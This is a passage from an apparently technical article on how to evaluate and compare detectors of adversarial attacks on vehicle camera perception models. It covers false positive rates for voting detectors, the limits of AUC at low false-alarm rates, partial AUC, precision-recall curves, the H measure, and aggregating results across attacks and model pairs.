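A detector with three checks has three thresholds, and fixing the FPR of each check does not fix the FPR of the vote. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5% of clean images. If the checks fail independently of each other, the chance that at least two of them fail on the same clean image is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. If all three always fail on the same images, the vote is no stricter than a single check, and its FPR is 5%.

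The vote can even flag more clean images than a single check does. Out of 1,000 clean images, each check flags 50, or 5%. Suppose 25 images fail only checks A and B, another 25 fail only B and C, and another 25 fail only A and C. The vote then flags all 75, or 7.5%.

In the detector of Klingner and colleagues, two checks could plausibly fail together. A shadow on the road has sharp edges in the image, but the depth map and the segmentation should have no edges there. Both checks that involve the image can then fail, and two failures are enough to raise an alarm.

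Detectors should therefore be compared using the FPR of the final vote. Klingner and colleagues seem to have fixed this rate, since they conclude that their detector wrongly classifies 5% of clean images as perturbed. But they define each check's threshold separately, as the value below which a chosen share of clean images falls, and do not explain how they chose the shares to give the vote a 5% FPR. If the checks were independent, each would have to flag about 13.5% of clean images for the vote to flag 5%. If they instead set each check to flag 5%, the vote's FPR could be anywhere between 0 and 7.5%, and their TPRs would not be comparable with those of a single-score detector.

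A tester can avoid the ambiguity by combining the three checks into one score. For each image, the tester converts each similarity to its percentile among clean images and takes the middle of the three percentiles as the score. If the percentiles are 2, 8 and 40, the score is 8. At least two checks fall below a given percentile exactly when the middle one does, so a threshold on this score reproduces the vote. The tester can then apply the six steps to this score, treating low values as suspicious.

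Raising an alarm when any check fails pushes the FPR up. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for image and network-traffic classifiers that adds random noise to an input, then measures the change in the target model's raw class scores and the change in a map of how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The detector rejects the input if either change is on the wrong side of its threshold. If each check had an FPR of 5%, the combined rate would be 9.75% for independent checks and 10% for checks that never failed together. To keep the whole detector at 5%, each check would need a rate of about 2.5%.

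Bhusal and colleagues learn their thresholds from clean samples only, so setting the FPR requires no attacked examples. However, noise changed the target model's output more for attacked images than for clean ones on handwritten digits, and less on more complex photographs. Attacked examples are therefore still needed to decide which side of the threshold should count as suspicious. Bhusal and colleagues also chose the amount of noise by comparing clean and attacked samples.

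### Measuring at 1% instead of 5%

A designer cannot infer a detector's TPR at 1% FPR from its TPR at 5%. Yun and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden jumps in how the target model represents an image from one layer to the next. It also measures how far the model's output moves when the image changes slightly. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 of the full pixel range. The table gives the TPR and the share of clean images that the target model classified correctly and the detector let through. It also gives the share of attacked images that the detector caught or the model classified correctly.

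| FPR | TPR | Clean images handled correctly | Attacked images handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.67% | 91.77% | 71.43% |
| 5% | 86.79% | 88.53% | 91.54% |
| 10% | 95.42% | 84.60% | 97.26% |
| 20% | 99.00% | 76.07% | 99.42% |

The detector misses about one attack in 22 at a 10% false positive rate but more than two in five at 1%, so the 10% figure alone would be misleading. Some of the misses at 1% are harmless because the model still classifies the image correctly, but 28.57% of the attacked images both fool the model and go undetected. A vehicle needs a false positive rate far below 1%, where the TPR could be much lower still.

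Yun and colleagues choose the operating point from an assumed attack probability p. Overall accuracy is (1 − p) times the share in the third column plus p times the share in the fourth. If at most 1% of inputs carry an attack, their method gives an FPR of 1%. If p is unknown, they use the product of the two shares, because overall accuracy can never be lower than that. The product is highest at an FPR of 10%, where it is 82.28%.

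The product of the two shares is a loose lower bound on overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the shares, so at worst it equals the smaller one. That minimum is 84.60% at an FPR of 10% and 88.53% at 5%, so a designer who knows nothing about p would be safer with 5%.

When attacks are rare, the comparison should include running no detector. The target model alone correctly classifies 92.49% of clean images and 25.75% of attacked ones. If 1% of inputs carry an attack, its overall accuracy is 91.82%, slightly above the 91.57% it has with the detector at 1% FPR. The detector improves overall accuracy only when more than about 1.6% of inputs carry an attack, because overall accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed attack as one error each. For a vehicle, the expected-cost rule is a better way to choose the operating point.

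*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and F1 scores in its main tables and leaves the TPR and FPR to an appendix. Its detector is 97.8% accurate against PGD on CIFAR-10. If half the test images carried an attack, that accuracy could mean an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 95.6%, or an FPR of 4.4% and a TPR of 100%. On clean video at 20 frames per second, the detector would raise no false flags in the first case and almost one a second in the other.

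### Fixing the true positive rate instead

Some researchers instead set the threshold so that the detector catches a fixed share of attacks, often 90%, and report the resulting FPR, where lower is better. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) reports results this way for attacks that alter words or letters to mislead a text classifier. Its best detector had an average FPR of 29.0% at a TPR of 90%, which would be far too high for a vehicle.

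The two conventions can rank detectors differently, because each uses one point on the ROC curve and the curves of two detectors may cross. Suppose detector A has the better TPR at 5% FPR, catching 85% of attacks while detector B catches 70%. Most of the attacks A misses look so clean that it needs an FPR of 30% to catch 90%. B reaches 90% at an FPR of 12%, so it ranks higher when detectors are compared by FPR at 90% TPR. A vehicle that cannot accept an FPR above 5% is better off with A.

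The results of Yun and colleagues contain a real crossing between FGSM and AutoAttack, two attacks on the same detector. AutoAttack combines four attack methods. The TPR for FGSM in these measurements differs slightly from the one in the earlier table.

| FPR | TPR for FGSM | TPR for AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.84% | 88.86% |
| 10% | 94.13% | 89.90% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 91.88% |
| 50% | 99.94% | 93.87% |

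At an FPR of 5%, the detector catches a larger share of AutoAttack images than FGSM images. But it reaches a TPR of 90% for FGSM at an FPR between 5% and 10%, while AutoAttack requires an FPR above 10%, so by that measure AutoAttack is harder to catch. About 6% of AutoAttack images get a lower detector score than the median clean image, so lowering the threshold raises the TPR very little.

The FPR at a fixed TPR can also rank detectors differently from AUC. Colombo and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how far a text lies from the training texts, averaging 270 tests for each. With scores from the output layer of one target model, the newer measure had the higher AUC, 0.919 against 0.901, but it also flagged more clean texts at a TPR of 90%, 35.8% against 32.3%. They warn that a small change in AUC can accompany a large change in FPR, and recommend comparing detectors on several metrics.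 The FPR also depended heavily on which clean texts they sampled. On one collection of film reviews, it varied by more than 30 percentage points for some attacks.

Fixing the TPR makes the threshold depend on the attacked examples, so each attack in a test gets its own threshold. Averaging the resulting FPRs describes a detector that changes its threshold to suit each attack, which a real detector in a vehicle cannot do without knowing the attack in advance. With a fixed FPR, the designer sets one threshold on clean driving data and can use it to measure the TPR for every attack, including those invented after the car left the factory.

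## What does AUC measure, and what can it hide?

AUC uses the whole ROC curve, so it does not require choosing a fixed FPR or TPR. However, most of the curve lies at FPRs far too high for a vehicle.

### Why the area equals a chance

If the threshold is set at the score of one clean frame, the TPR is the share of attacked inputs that score higher than that frame. Averaging this TPR over all clean frames gives the AUC, which is therefore the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean frame.

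The area under the curve is the same average. With n clean frames, the curve moves right by 1/n each time the threshold passes a clean score, and its height there is the TPR at that score. The area therefore consists of n strips, each 1/n wide, and their sum is the average height:

AUC = (TPR at clean score 1 + … + TPR at clean score n) / n.

A tie counts as half because the curve then moves diagonally, and the strip gains only half the extra height.

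The Mann-Whitney U statistic is the number of pairs in which the attacked input ranks higher. Statisticians use it to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. With m attacked and n clean inputs, AUC = U/(m × n). In the earlier example with ten images of each kind, U was 84.5 and the AUC was 0.845.

AUC can also be expressed as an average over attacked inputs. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes it as 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each attacked input's score. So 1 − AUC is the FPR that the detector needs, on average, to catch an attack. At 20 frames per second, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to 3,600 flagged clean frames an hour, and 0.999 to 72. A few difficult attacks can account for most of this average. In the ten-image example, the average FPR is 15.5%, but three of the attacks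 can be caught with no false alarms and one needs an FPR of 60%.

### Why researchers use it

Hand (2009) criticises AUC in *Measuring classifier performance* but grants that it is objective, since two researchers with the same scores get the same AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors that use different scales. It also doesn't depend on the base rate. If the ten-image test contained 99 copies of each clean image, every attacked image would still outrank the same share of clean ones, and the AUC would still be 0.845.

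AUC can also show that a detector separates clean images from attacked ones well, even when its threshold is badly chosen. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a detector on FGSM images and tested it on a weak PGD attack. The detector gave each image a score between 0 and 1 and flagged scores above 0.5. Half the test images were clean, and its accuracy was only 50.4%, yet its AUC was 0.999. Nearly all scores were far below 0.5, but about 99% of the clean images scored between 0.000001 and 0.001, and over 99% of the attacked ones scored above 0.001. A threshold of 0.001 would have made the detector over 99% accurate. The AUC alone doesn't show that the detector missed nearly every attack at the 0.5 threshold.

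An AUC below 0.5, the value for guessing, means that the detector tends to score attacked inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Hand points out that reversing the scores would raise the AUC above 0.5. Sterneck and colleagues measured an AUC of 0 for two attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker computed these perturbations on a different network and transferred them to the target model. With its scores reversed, the detector would catch every one of them. But a detector of the same design had an AUC of at least 0.999 when the attacker used the target model itself, so the reversed detector would probably miss those attacks.

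Hendrycks and Gimpel rate an AUC above 0.9 as excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 as good, 0.7 to 0.8 as fair, 0.6 to 0.7 as poor, and anything lower as a fail. They call this scale debatable and imprecise.

### What a high AUC means at a low false positive rate

A simple model shows how little an "excellent" AUC can mean for a vehicle. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacked scores have the same spread, but their mean is d. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so

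AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If z is the score that a share α of clean frames exceed, then

TPR at FPR α = Φ(d − z).

Suppose a detector's scores for clean and attacked frames follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.95 then means that the average scores are 2.33 standard deviations apart. An FPR of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average, which is also the attacked average, so the detector catches half the attacks. Allowing only one false flag in 72,000 frames, or one an hour at 20 frames per second, raises the threshold to 4.19 standard deviations above the clean average, and the detector catches only 3% of attacks.

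| AUC | d | TPR at 5% FPR | at 1% | at 0.1% | at 1 in 72,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 18% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 57% |

A small increase in AUC, from 0.99 to 0.999, triples the share of attacks caught at one false alarm an hour. The same increase makes much less difference at a false positive rate of 5%.

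### Two detectors with the same AUC

Real scores may not follow this model, and the AUC does not show whether they do. If the clean scores stay the same but the attacked scores have standard deviation s, then AUC = Φ(d/√(1 + s²)) and TPR = Φ((d − z)/s). The AUC is again 0.95 when s = 2 and d = 3.68, or when s = 0.5 and d = 1.84.

| FPR | Widely spread attack scores (s = 2) | Equal spread (s = 1) | Tightly grouped attack scores (s = 0.5) |
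|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 1% | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 22% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 72,000 | 40% | 3% | 0.0001% |

A detector that gives attacks widely spread scores rates many of them as more suspicious than any normal frame, but a few look clean. If the scores are tightly grouped instead, nearly every attack looks a little suspicious, but almost none stands out from the strangest clean frames. The two detectors' ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 11%. A vehicle needs the detector with widely spread scores because it catches more attacks below that rate, even though the other detector is better over most of the curve.

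At one false flag in 72,000 frames, the detector with tightly grouped scores flags a smaller share of attacked inputs than of clean ones, so it does worse than guessing. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the ROC curves of real classifiers also fall below the diagonal, which represents guessing, near one end quite often.

ROC curves often cross. Hand argues that researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, often successive versions of one design, and that one such classifier's curve is unlikely to lie above the other's everywhere. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best along the whole curve.

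### What AUC alone guarantees

AUC does set a minimum for the TPR, whatever the distribution of scores. Suppose the TPR at FPR α is t. The ROC curve never falls, so everywhere to the left of α its height is at most t. The area above the curve, which is 1 − AUC, must therefore contain a rectangle of width α and height 1 − t. So α(1 − t) is at most 1 − AUC, which gives

TPR at FPR α ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/α.

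An AUC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 98% at an FPR of 5% and at least 90% at 1%, but guarantees nothing at 0.1%. Guaranteeing a TPR of 90% at one false flag in 72,000 frames requires an AUC of at least 0.9999986. Published figures are rarely that precise. An AUC reported as 1.000 could be 0.9995 before rounding, which guarantees a TPR of only 50% at an FPR of 0.1% and nothing at 0.05%.

The guarantee is pessimistic for most detectors. In the equal-spread model, an AUC of 0.999 gives a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 0.1%, where the guaranteed TPR is zero. For an example of the worst case, suppose detector A scores the 0.1% of clean frames with low sun on a dirty lens above every attack, and all other clean frames below every attack. Its AUC is 0.999, but it catches no attacks unless its threshold is low enough to flag all those frames, about 72 an hour.

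Detector B has an AUC of only 0.95. It scores 95% of attacks above every clean frame and the other 5% below every clean frame, so it catches 95% of attacks with no false alarms. If the vehicle can't accept an FPR of 0.1%, detector B is far better, even though its AUC is lower.

### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

One remedy is the partial AUC, which is the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and a maximum α. Dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range. Hand credits McClish (1989) and Dodd and Pepe (2003) with versions of AUC that restrict the range in this way.

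A perfect detector has a partial AUC of α, and guessing gives α²/2, so the raw number depends heavily on the chosen limit. McClish's standardised form rescales it so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)].

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.950 |
| Standardised partial AUC up to 1% FPR | 0.950 | 0.975 |
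| Standardised partial AUC up to 0.1% FPR | 0.500 | 0.975 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 100% | 95% |
| TPR at 0.05% FPR | 0% | 95% |

The partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.1% reveals detector A's problem, but the ranking can depend on the chosen limit. The partial AUC up to 1% also favours detector B, although detector A catches more attacks at an FPR of exactly 1%. This is because the partial AUC averages over all lower rates, including those at which A catches nothing.

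The standardised value can make a detector sound better than it is. With a false positive rate limit of 1%, a detector that catches half the attacks on average over that range gets about 0.75. A small range also leaves few clean frames for measuring the partial AUC. In a test with 1,000 clean frames, the partial AUC up to 0.1% depends on only one clean frame, the one with the highest score.

Another remedy is to plot the ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis, which makes the step from 0.01% to 0.1% as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. On an ordinary axis 10 centimetres wide, all false positive rates below 1% fit in one millimetre. The logarithmic plot shows where curves cross and lets readers look up the true positive rate at the FPR they care about. But it doesn't give a single number for ranking detectors, and the area under this curve is no longer the chance that an attacked input scores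 higher than a clean one. The axis also can't show an FPR of zero, and its lowest rates still depend on a handful of clean frames.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR, also called recall. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all values of TPR. On a test set, this is calculated by setting the threshold at each attacked input's score in turn and averaging the resulting precisions. For the ten-image example, the average precision is 0.844, almost the same as the AUC. With 99 copies of each clean image, the average precision drops to 0.326, while the AUC stays at 0.845.

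This sensitivity to the base rate is useful if the test set's base rate is realistic, but in test sets for attack detectors it rarely is. A tester can instead calculate precision from the TPR, the FPR and an assumed base rate. If one frame in a thousand carries an attack, at an FPR of 0.1% the detector with widely spread scores has a precision of 38%, and the one with tightly grouped scores has a precision of 0.6%. If one frame in a million does, the precisions fall to 0.06% and 0.0006%, and on an ordinary plot both curves would almost touch the horizontal axis at this point.

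*Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one detector's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves rank the two detectors the same way. If the ROC curves cross, the two areas can rank the detectors differently, and the precision-recall area then favours the detector that does better at low FPR. However, a precision-recall curve measured on a small or very unbalanced sample is an imprecise estimate of the true one.

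Hendrycks and Gimpel report both AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve for a test in which half the images carried an attack. Against an attack that works in many small steps, their main detector had an AUC of 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs, and 0.928 on CIFAR-10. The precision-recall areas were 0.935 and 0.912, so the attacks were easier to detect on Tiny-ImageNet by that measure, but slightly easier on CIFAR-10 by AUC.

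McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is always the better measure when one class is rare. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on which mistakes matter, whatever the base rate. They prove that when a clean input scores just above an attacked one, swapping the two improves the AUC by the same amount wherever they rank, but improves the precision-recall area more if they are among the highest scores. In the ten-image example, swapping the clean image at 0.80 with the attacked one at 0.75 raises the AUC by 0.01 and the average precision by 0.020. Swapping the clean image at 0.25 with the attacked one at 0.22 raises the AUC by the same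 amount, but the average precision by only 0.004.

They therefore recommend AUC if it is unknown how harmful each kind of error is or if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and the area under the precision-recall curve if a false alarm is worse. The advice about misses is misleading for a vehicle, because attacks are so rare that the part of the curve with the highest scores usually matters most, even if a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example.

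The precision-recall area can also favour one group of inputs over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall area. This mainly helped the first group, and in one version of the simulation it worsened the ranking within the second. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positive cases. If a driving test set had many more attacks on city streets than on motorways, tuning a detector to increase its precision-recall area could favour city streets.

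### Does AUC compare detectors fairly?

Hand raises a more basic objection to AUC than the problem of crossing curves. Each point on an ROC curve minimizes expected cost for one ratio of error costs, which depends on the slope of the curve at that point. AUC averages over the whole curve, so it also averages over cost ratios, with weights that depend on the detector's own scores.

In the equal-spread model with one attacked frame in a million, 1% FPR is the best setting for a detector with an AUC of 0.95 if a missed attack is about 67,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a detector with an AUC of 0.999, it is the best setting if a missed attack is about 540,000 times as harmful. But the harm from a crash doesn't depend on which detector the car has. Hand compares weighing errors differently for each detector to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on the person's height.

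He describes two ROC curves that both have an AUC of 0.75. For one curve, the AUC implies a chance of about 70% that the two kinds of error are equally serious, and for the other it implies a chance of zero.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every detector. It takes the loss at the best threshold for each ratio, averages these losses, and rescales the average so that a perfect detector scores 1. On a small set of bank customers, one classifier had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and another had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. The two measures ranked the classifiers in opposite orders, although both classifiers were too close to guessing to be much use.

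Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's objection depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They assume instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input, and that every balance between the two kinds of error is equally likely. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, the expected loss is then

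(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

This formula is the same for every detector, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. They also point out that the ranking interpretation was never in doubt, because the chance that an attacked input outranks a clean one does not depend on costs.

The reply shows that AUC can be a consistent measure, but its assumptions do not suit a vehicle. With thresholds chosen this way, even a perfect detector would flag a quarter of all clean frames on average, or five a second. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) describes both positions and argues that AUC is of limited value because it mixes a detector's performance at one operating point with its performance at all the others.

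The H measure also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution of cost ratios. Flach and colleagues show that the H measure is a variant of the older area under the cost curve, and see no stronger justification for Hand's distribution than for a uniform one. Hand's original default treated both classes alike, which is a poor fit for rare events. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore proposed a default that depends on the base rate. If one input in a thousand is positive, the most likely cost ratio under the new default makes a miss about a thousand times as serious as a false alarm.

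Even this default works poorly at a base rate of one in a million. It gives nearly all its weight to cost ratios at which the risk of a false alarm is hardly ever worth taking. In a test with a thousand clean frames, H would be little more than the share of attacks that score higher than every clean frame. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend that researchers choose their own distribution when they know something about the costs. A vehicle designer who can estimate both the costs and the base rate can compare detectors directly by expected cost, each at its own best threshold.

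## How are results compared across attacks and target models?

An AUC measures how well one detector performs on one set of attacked inputs, but researchers usually test several sets. They vary the attack, its strength and the target model, and calculate an AUC for each combination. For example, three attacks at five strengths on two target models give a grid of 30 AUCs.

Detectors cannot be ranked from a single cell, because the ranking can change from one cell to the next. Kaul and colleagues tested two older methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of clean images, and feature squeezing compares the target model's output before and after simplifying the image. For PGD attacks on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector had the higher F1 score (0.91 against 0.71), but for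 PGD attacks on a vision transformer, feature squeezing scored higher (0.75 against 0.65).

Changing the attack can also reverse the ranking of detectors. In the main accuracy comparison, the Mahalanobis detector labeled 91.3% of images correctly for PGD, while feature squeezing labeled 74.4% correctly. For AutoAttack, the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy was 68.9% and feature squeezing's was 82.7%.

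### Reducing the grid to one number

Researchers can average the results across cells, report the worst cell, or pool the scores from all cells and calculate a single AUC. Each method can rank a different detector first. This invented grid compares three detectors on a weak and a strong attack against two target models, with the same number of frames in every cell.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
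|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack, model 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Strong attack, model 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Weak attack, model 2 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Strong attack, model 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| **Mean of cells** | **0.92** | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| **Worst cell** | 0.68 | **0.90** | 0.84 |
| **Pooled scores** | 0.80 | 0.79 | **0.88** |

The pooled row requires more information than the cells contain. Pooling compares each of the four attacked groups with the clean scores from both target models, which makes eight comparisons, and only four of them are cells of the grid. Suppose that detectors A and B give higher scores to everything when they watch model 2. Attacked inputs for model 2 then outrank all the clean scores from model 1, which adds two comparisons of 1.00. Attacked inputs for model 1 outrank only 36% of the clean scores from model 2, which adds two of 0.36. The pooled AUC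 of detector A is the average of all eight:

(1.00 + 1.00 + 0.68 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.36 + 0.36) / 8 = 0.80.

Detector C gives clean frames the same scores with either model, so its pooled AUC equals the mean of its per-cell AUCs. This holds for any detector whose clean scores have the same distribution in every cell, provided the cells contain equal numbers of attacked inputs. If those numbers differ, the pooled AUC is the mean weighted by them.

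Pooling is the right test if one threshold must apply to every cell, for example if the same car drives by day and by night. It is too strict if each target model can have its own threshold. In that case, a tester can convert each score to its percentile among the clean scores for the same model. This leaves the results within each cell unchanged and raises the pooled AUCs of A and B to 0.92 and 0.90.

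The mean depends on which cells the testers include. A grid with five strengths of PGD and one printed patch gives PGD five times the weight of the patch, although an attacker on the road may be more likely to use a patch. The mean can also hide a low score in one cell. *FeatureLens* (2025), which describes a detector that uses only image features, reports an AUC of 99.42% across 16 combinations of training and test attacks. If this is a simple average, one combination could have an AUC as low as 90.7% with the other 15 at 100%. The full results are in an appendix.

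The lowest AUC in the grid is the natural figure for security, because an attacker who can choose the attack will look for the one the detector handles worst. But any detector's AUC approaches 0.5 if the attack is weak enough, because the attacked images are then almost identical to the clean ones. The lowest AUC is therefore informative only if that attack harms the target model, so the grid should show the damage next to each AUC. The lowest of many measured AUCs also tends to be below its true value because of sampling error. The cell with the lowest AUC also need not have the lowest TPR at the FPR a vehicle can accept, since ROC curves can cross.

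Kaul and colleagues' own detector has a mean accuracy of 96.3% across 13 types of attack, but its lowest accuracy is 85.7%, on images with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels. The detector looks for differences between two representations of an image, and blur distorts both in similar ways. The blur result may matter more for cars than most of the others, because an attacker can blur a camera's picture with sound waves.

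Error rates from different domains may also not be comparable, in which case their average means little, according to a warning by Webb quoted in *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016). For example, an AUC of 0.95 may be easier to achieve on motorway images than on city streets. *AUPIMO* (2024), which compares visual anomaly detectors, found that every detector's results differed greatly between datasets and that none did well on all of them.

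Instead of averaging the AUCs, the tester can rank the detectors within each cell and average the ranks. In the invented grid, A has an average rank of 1.5, and B and C both have 2.25. The Friedman test, which *Expected Similarity Estimation* adopts on the advice of the computer scientist Demšar, then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Testing every pair of detectors separately is more likely to find differences that are due to chance. Seven detectors make 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about one pair would appear to differ even if all seven were equally good. The Friedman test assumes that cells are independent, but cells that share the same clean frames are not. Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so A's failure in one cell affects its average rank no more than a narrow defeat would.

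### Thirty pairs of models on street images

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, of the chip maker Qualcomm, provide a large grid for driving. With m matches among N_det boxes and N_seg masks, their detector's consistency score is

C = 2m / (N_det + N_seg).

A box and a mask overlap enough to match if, for example, they share more than half the area they cover together.

The researchers paired each of six object detectors with each of five segmentation models, making 30 pairs, and tested them on 1,000 clean images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. They used PGD with ε at 16/255 to attack each of the 11 models separately, producing 11 attacked copies of the image set. For each pair, they measured one AUC for attacks on the object detector and one for attacks on the segmentation model, giving 60 AUCs. All exceeded 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the highest was 99.9%. The individual values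 appear only in a chart.

The lower end of that range would be poor for a vehicle, because in the equal-spread model an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a TPR of about 19% at an FPR of 1%. The grid also covers only attacks on one of the pair's own models, but a perturbation computed on a third model can still do damage. For instance, the attack on a RetinaNet object detector with a transformer backbone cut the accuracy score of a Faster R-CNN object detector from 30.2 to 11.8.

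Stronger attacks did more damage and produced a higher AUC. This table gives the accuracy scores of one pair, a Faster R-CNN object detector and a Mask R-CNN segmentation model, during PGD attacks on the object detector.

| ε (out of 255) | Object detector | Segmentation model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 28.4 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 25.4 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 18.7 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
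| 16 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

An attack at ε = 4/255 is harder to detect than one at 16/255, but it still reduces the object detector's accuracy by more than a third. The headline figures of 85%, 95% and 99.9% are for the strongest attack, which is the easiest to detect.

### Why similar models make the best pair

The best pairs combined models with similar designs and similar backbones (the part of a network that turns the image into features that the rest of the network uses). This is surprising because an attack on one model usually harms another with the same backbone, and a detector that compares two models seems to need one of them to remain correct.

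Two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The attack on Faster R-CNN made both models in the table above report objects that were not there, but these objects differed in number, size and class, so few of the false boxes matched a false mask. For pairs like this, the average consistency score fell as low as 0.

Similar models also agree more on clean images, which widens the gap between clean and attacked scores. For example, two similar models might report 10 boxes and 10 masks on a clean street, with 9 matches, so C is 0.90. Under attack they report 40 boxes and 30 masks with 2 matches, and C drops to 0.06. If the same object detector is paired with a segmentation model that reports 25 masks on the clean street, still with 9 matches, C is only 0.51. If an attack on the segmentation model then leaves 10 boxes, 30 masks and 6 matches, C is 0.30. A clean image of a crowded junction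 could easily score that low, so the scores for clean and attacked images overlap and the AUC falls.

Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a transformer backbone, behaved much like the second model in this invented example, reporting many objects even on clean images. PGD reduced its accuracy score from 21.0 to 2.8, while the other four segmentation models fell to 0.01. Faster R-CNN scored 24.7 under the attack on Mask2Former, not far below its clean score.

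Mask2Former's weaknesses may explain the lower AUCs better than a difference in backbones does. Chen and colleagues give average consistency scores for one pair of models, which appears from its accuracy figures to be the RetinaNet with a transformer backbone and a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet backbone. Although these backbones differ, the score fell from 0.91 on clean images to 0.10 when PGD attacked the object detector and 0.06 when it attacked the segmentation model.

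The advice to choose similar models is based on one kind of attack and a small set of models. It also assumes that the attacker targets only one of the two models. Chen and colleagues found that an attack designed to keep both models' outputs consistent was harder to detect.

### What the 99.9% refers to

Chen and colleagues report 99.9% for two different measures. It is the best AUC in the grid, and it is also the detection rate in a comparison with RobustDet, the method for hardening an object detector. They define detection rate as the TPR on one set of attacked images. They give this rate as 100% in the text next to the comparison and as 99.9% again in the conclusion, a difference of one attacked image in 1,000.

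An AUC of 99.9% means something very different from a TPR of 99.9%, and a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues report neither the threshold nor the FPR in the main text or the appendices.

The AUC does not fill the gap. Rearranging the minimum TPR that an AUC guarantees gives

FPR ≤ (1 − AUC) / (1 − TPR) = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1.

The two published figures are therefore compatible with any FPR. A very high FPR is unlikely, since the consistency scores of clean and attacked images hardly overlap for the best pairs. But even an FPR of 1% would flag 720 clean frames an hour, and the published results don't rule that out.

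The comparison with RobustDet also compares two different quantities. RobustDet raises no alarms, so its "detection rate" of 19% is the share of attacked images on which the hardened model's output was close enough to the correct answer. The detector's 99.9% is the share of attacked images it flags. A flag only warns that something is wrong, whereas RobustDet gives the car a usable output in the 19% of cases it gets right.

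### A detector that names the attack

The AD² detector of Sahu and colleagues classifies each input as normal, blurred, containing ghost objects, or containing coloured strips. A small convolutional network condenses each camera image into 64 numbers. One transformer, a network that relates all its inputs to each other, compares the images from the three cameras, and another compares successive frames. A final layer then chooses the class. The detector has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per input on a graphics card, compared with 23.5 million parameters and 0.26 milliseconds for CyberDet, the strongest rival in the test.

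Sahu and colleagues used different CARLA routes for training and testing. Their results have one column per attack and do not separate attack strengths. They calculate a TPR, FPR and AUC for each of the four classes by treating it as positive and the others as negative. For the "normal" class, this reverses the usual meaning of the rates. The TPR is the share of clean inputs that the detector labels normal, so the false alarm rate is 1 minus the TPR. The FPR is the share of attacked inputs that it labels normal, or missed attacks.

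| Method | TPR for "normal" | FPR for "normal" | False alarm rate | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 0.007 | 0.0 | 99.3% | 0% |
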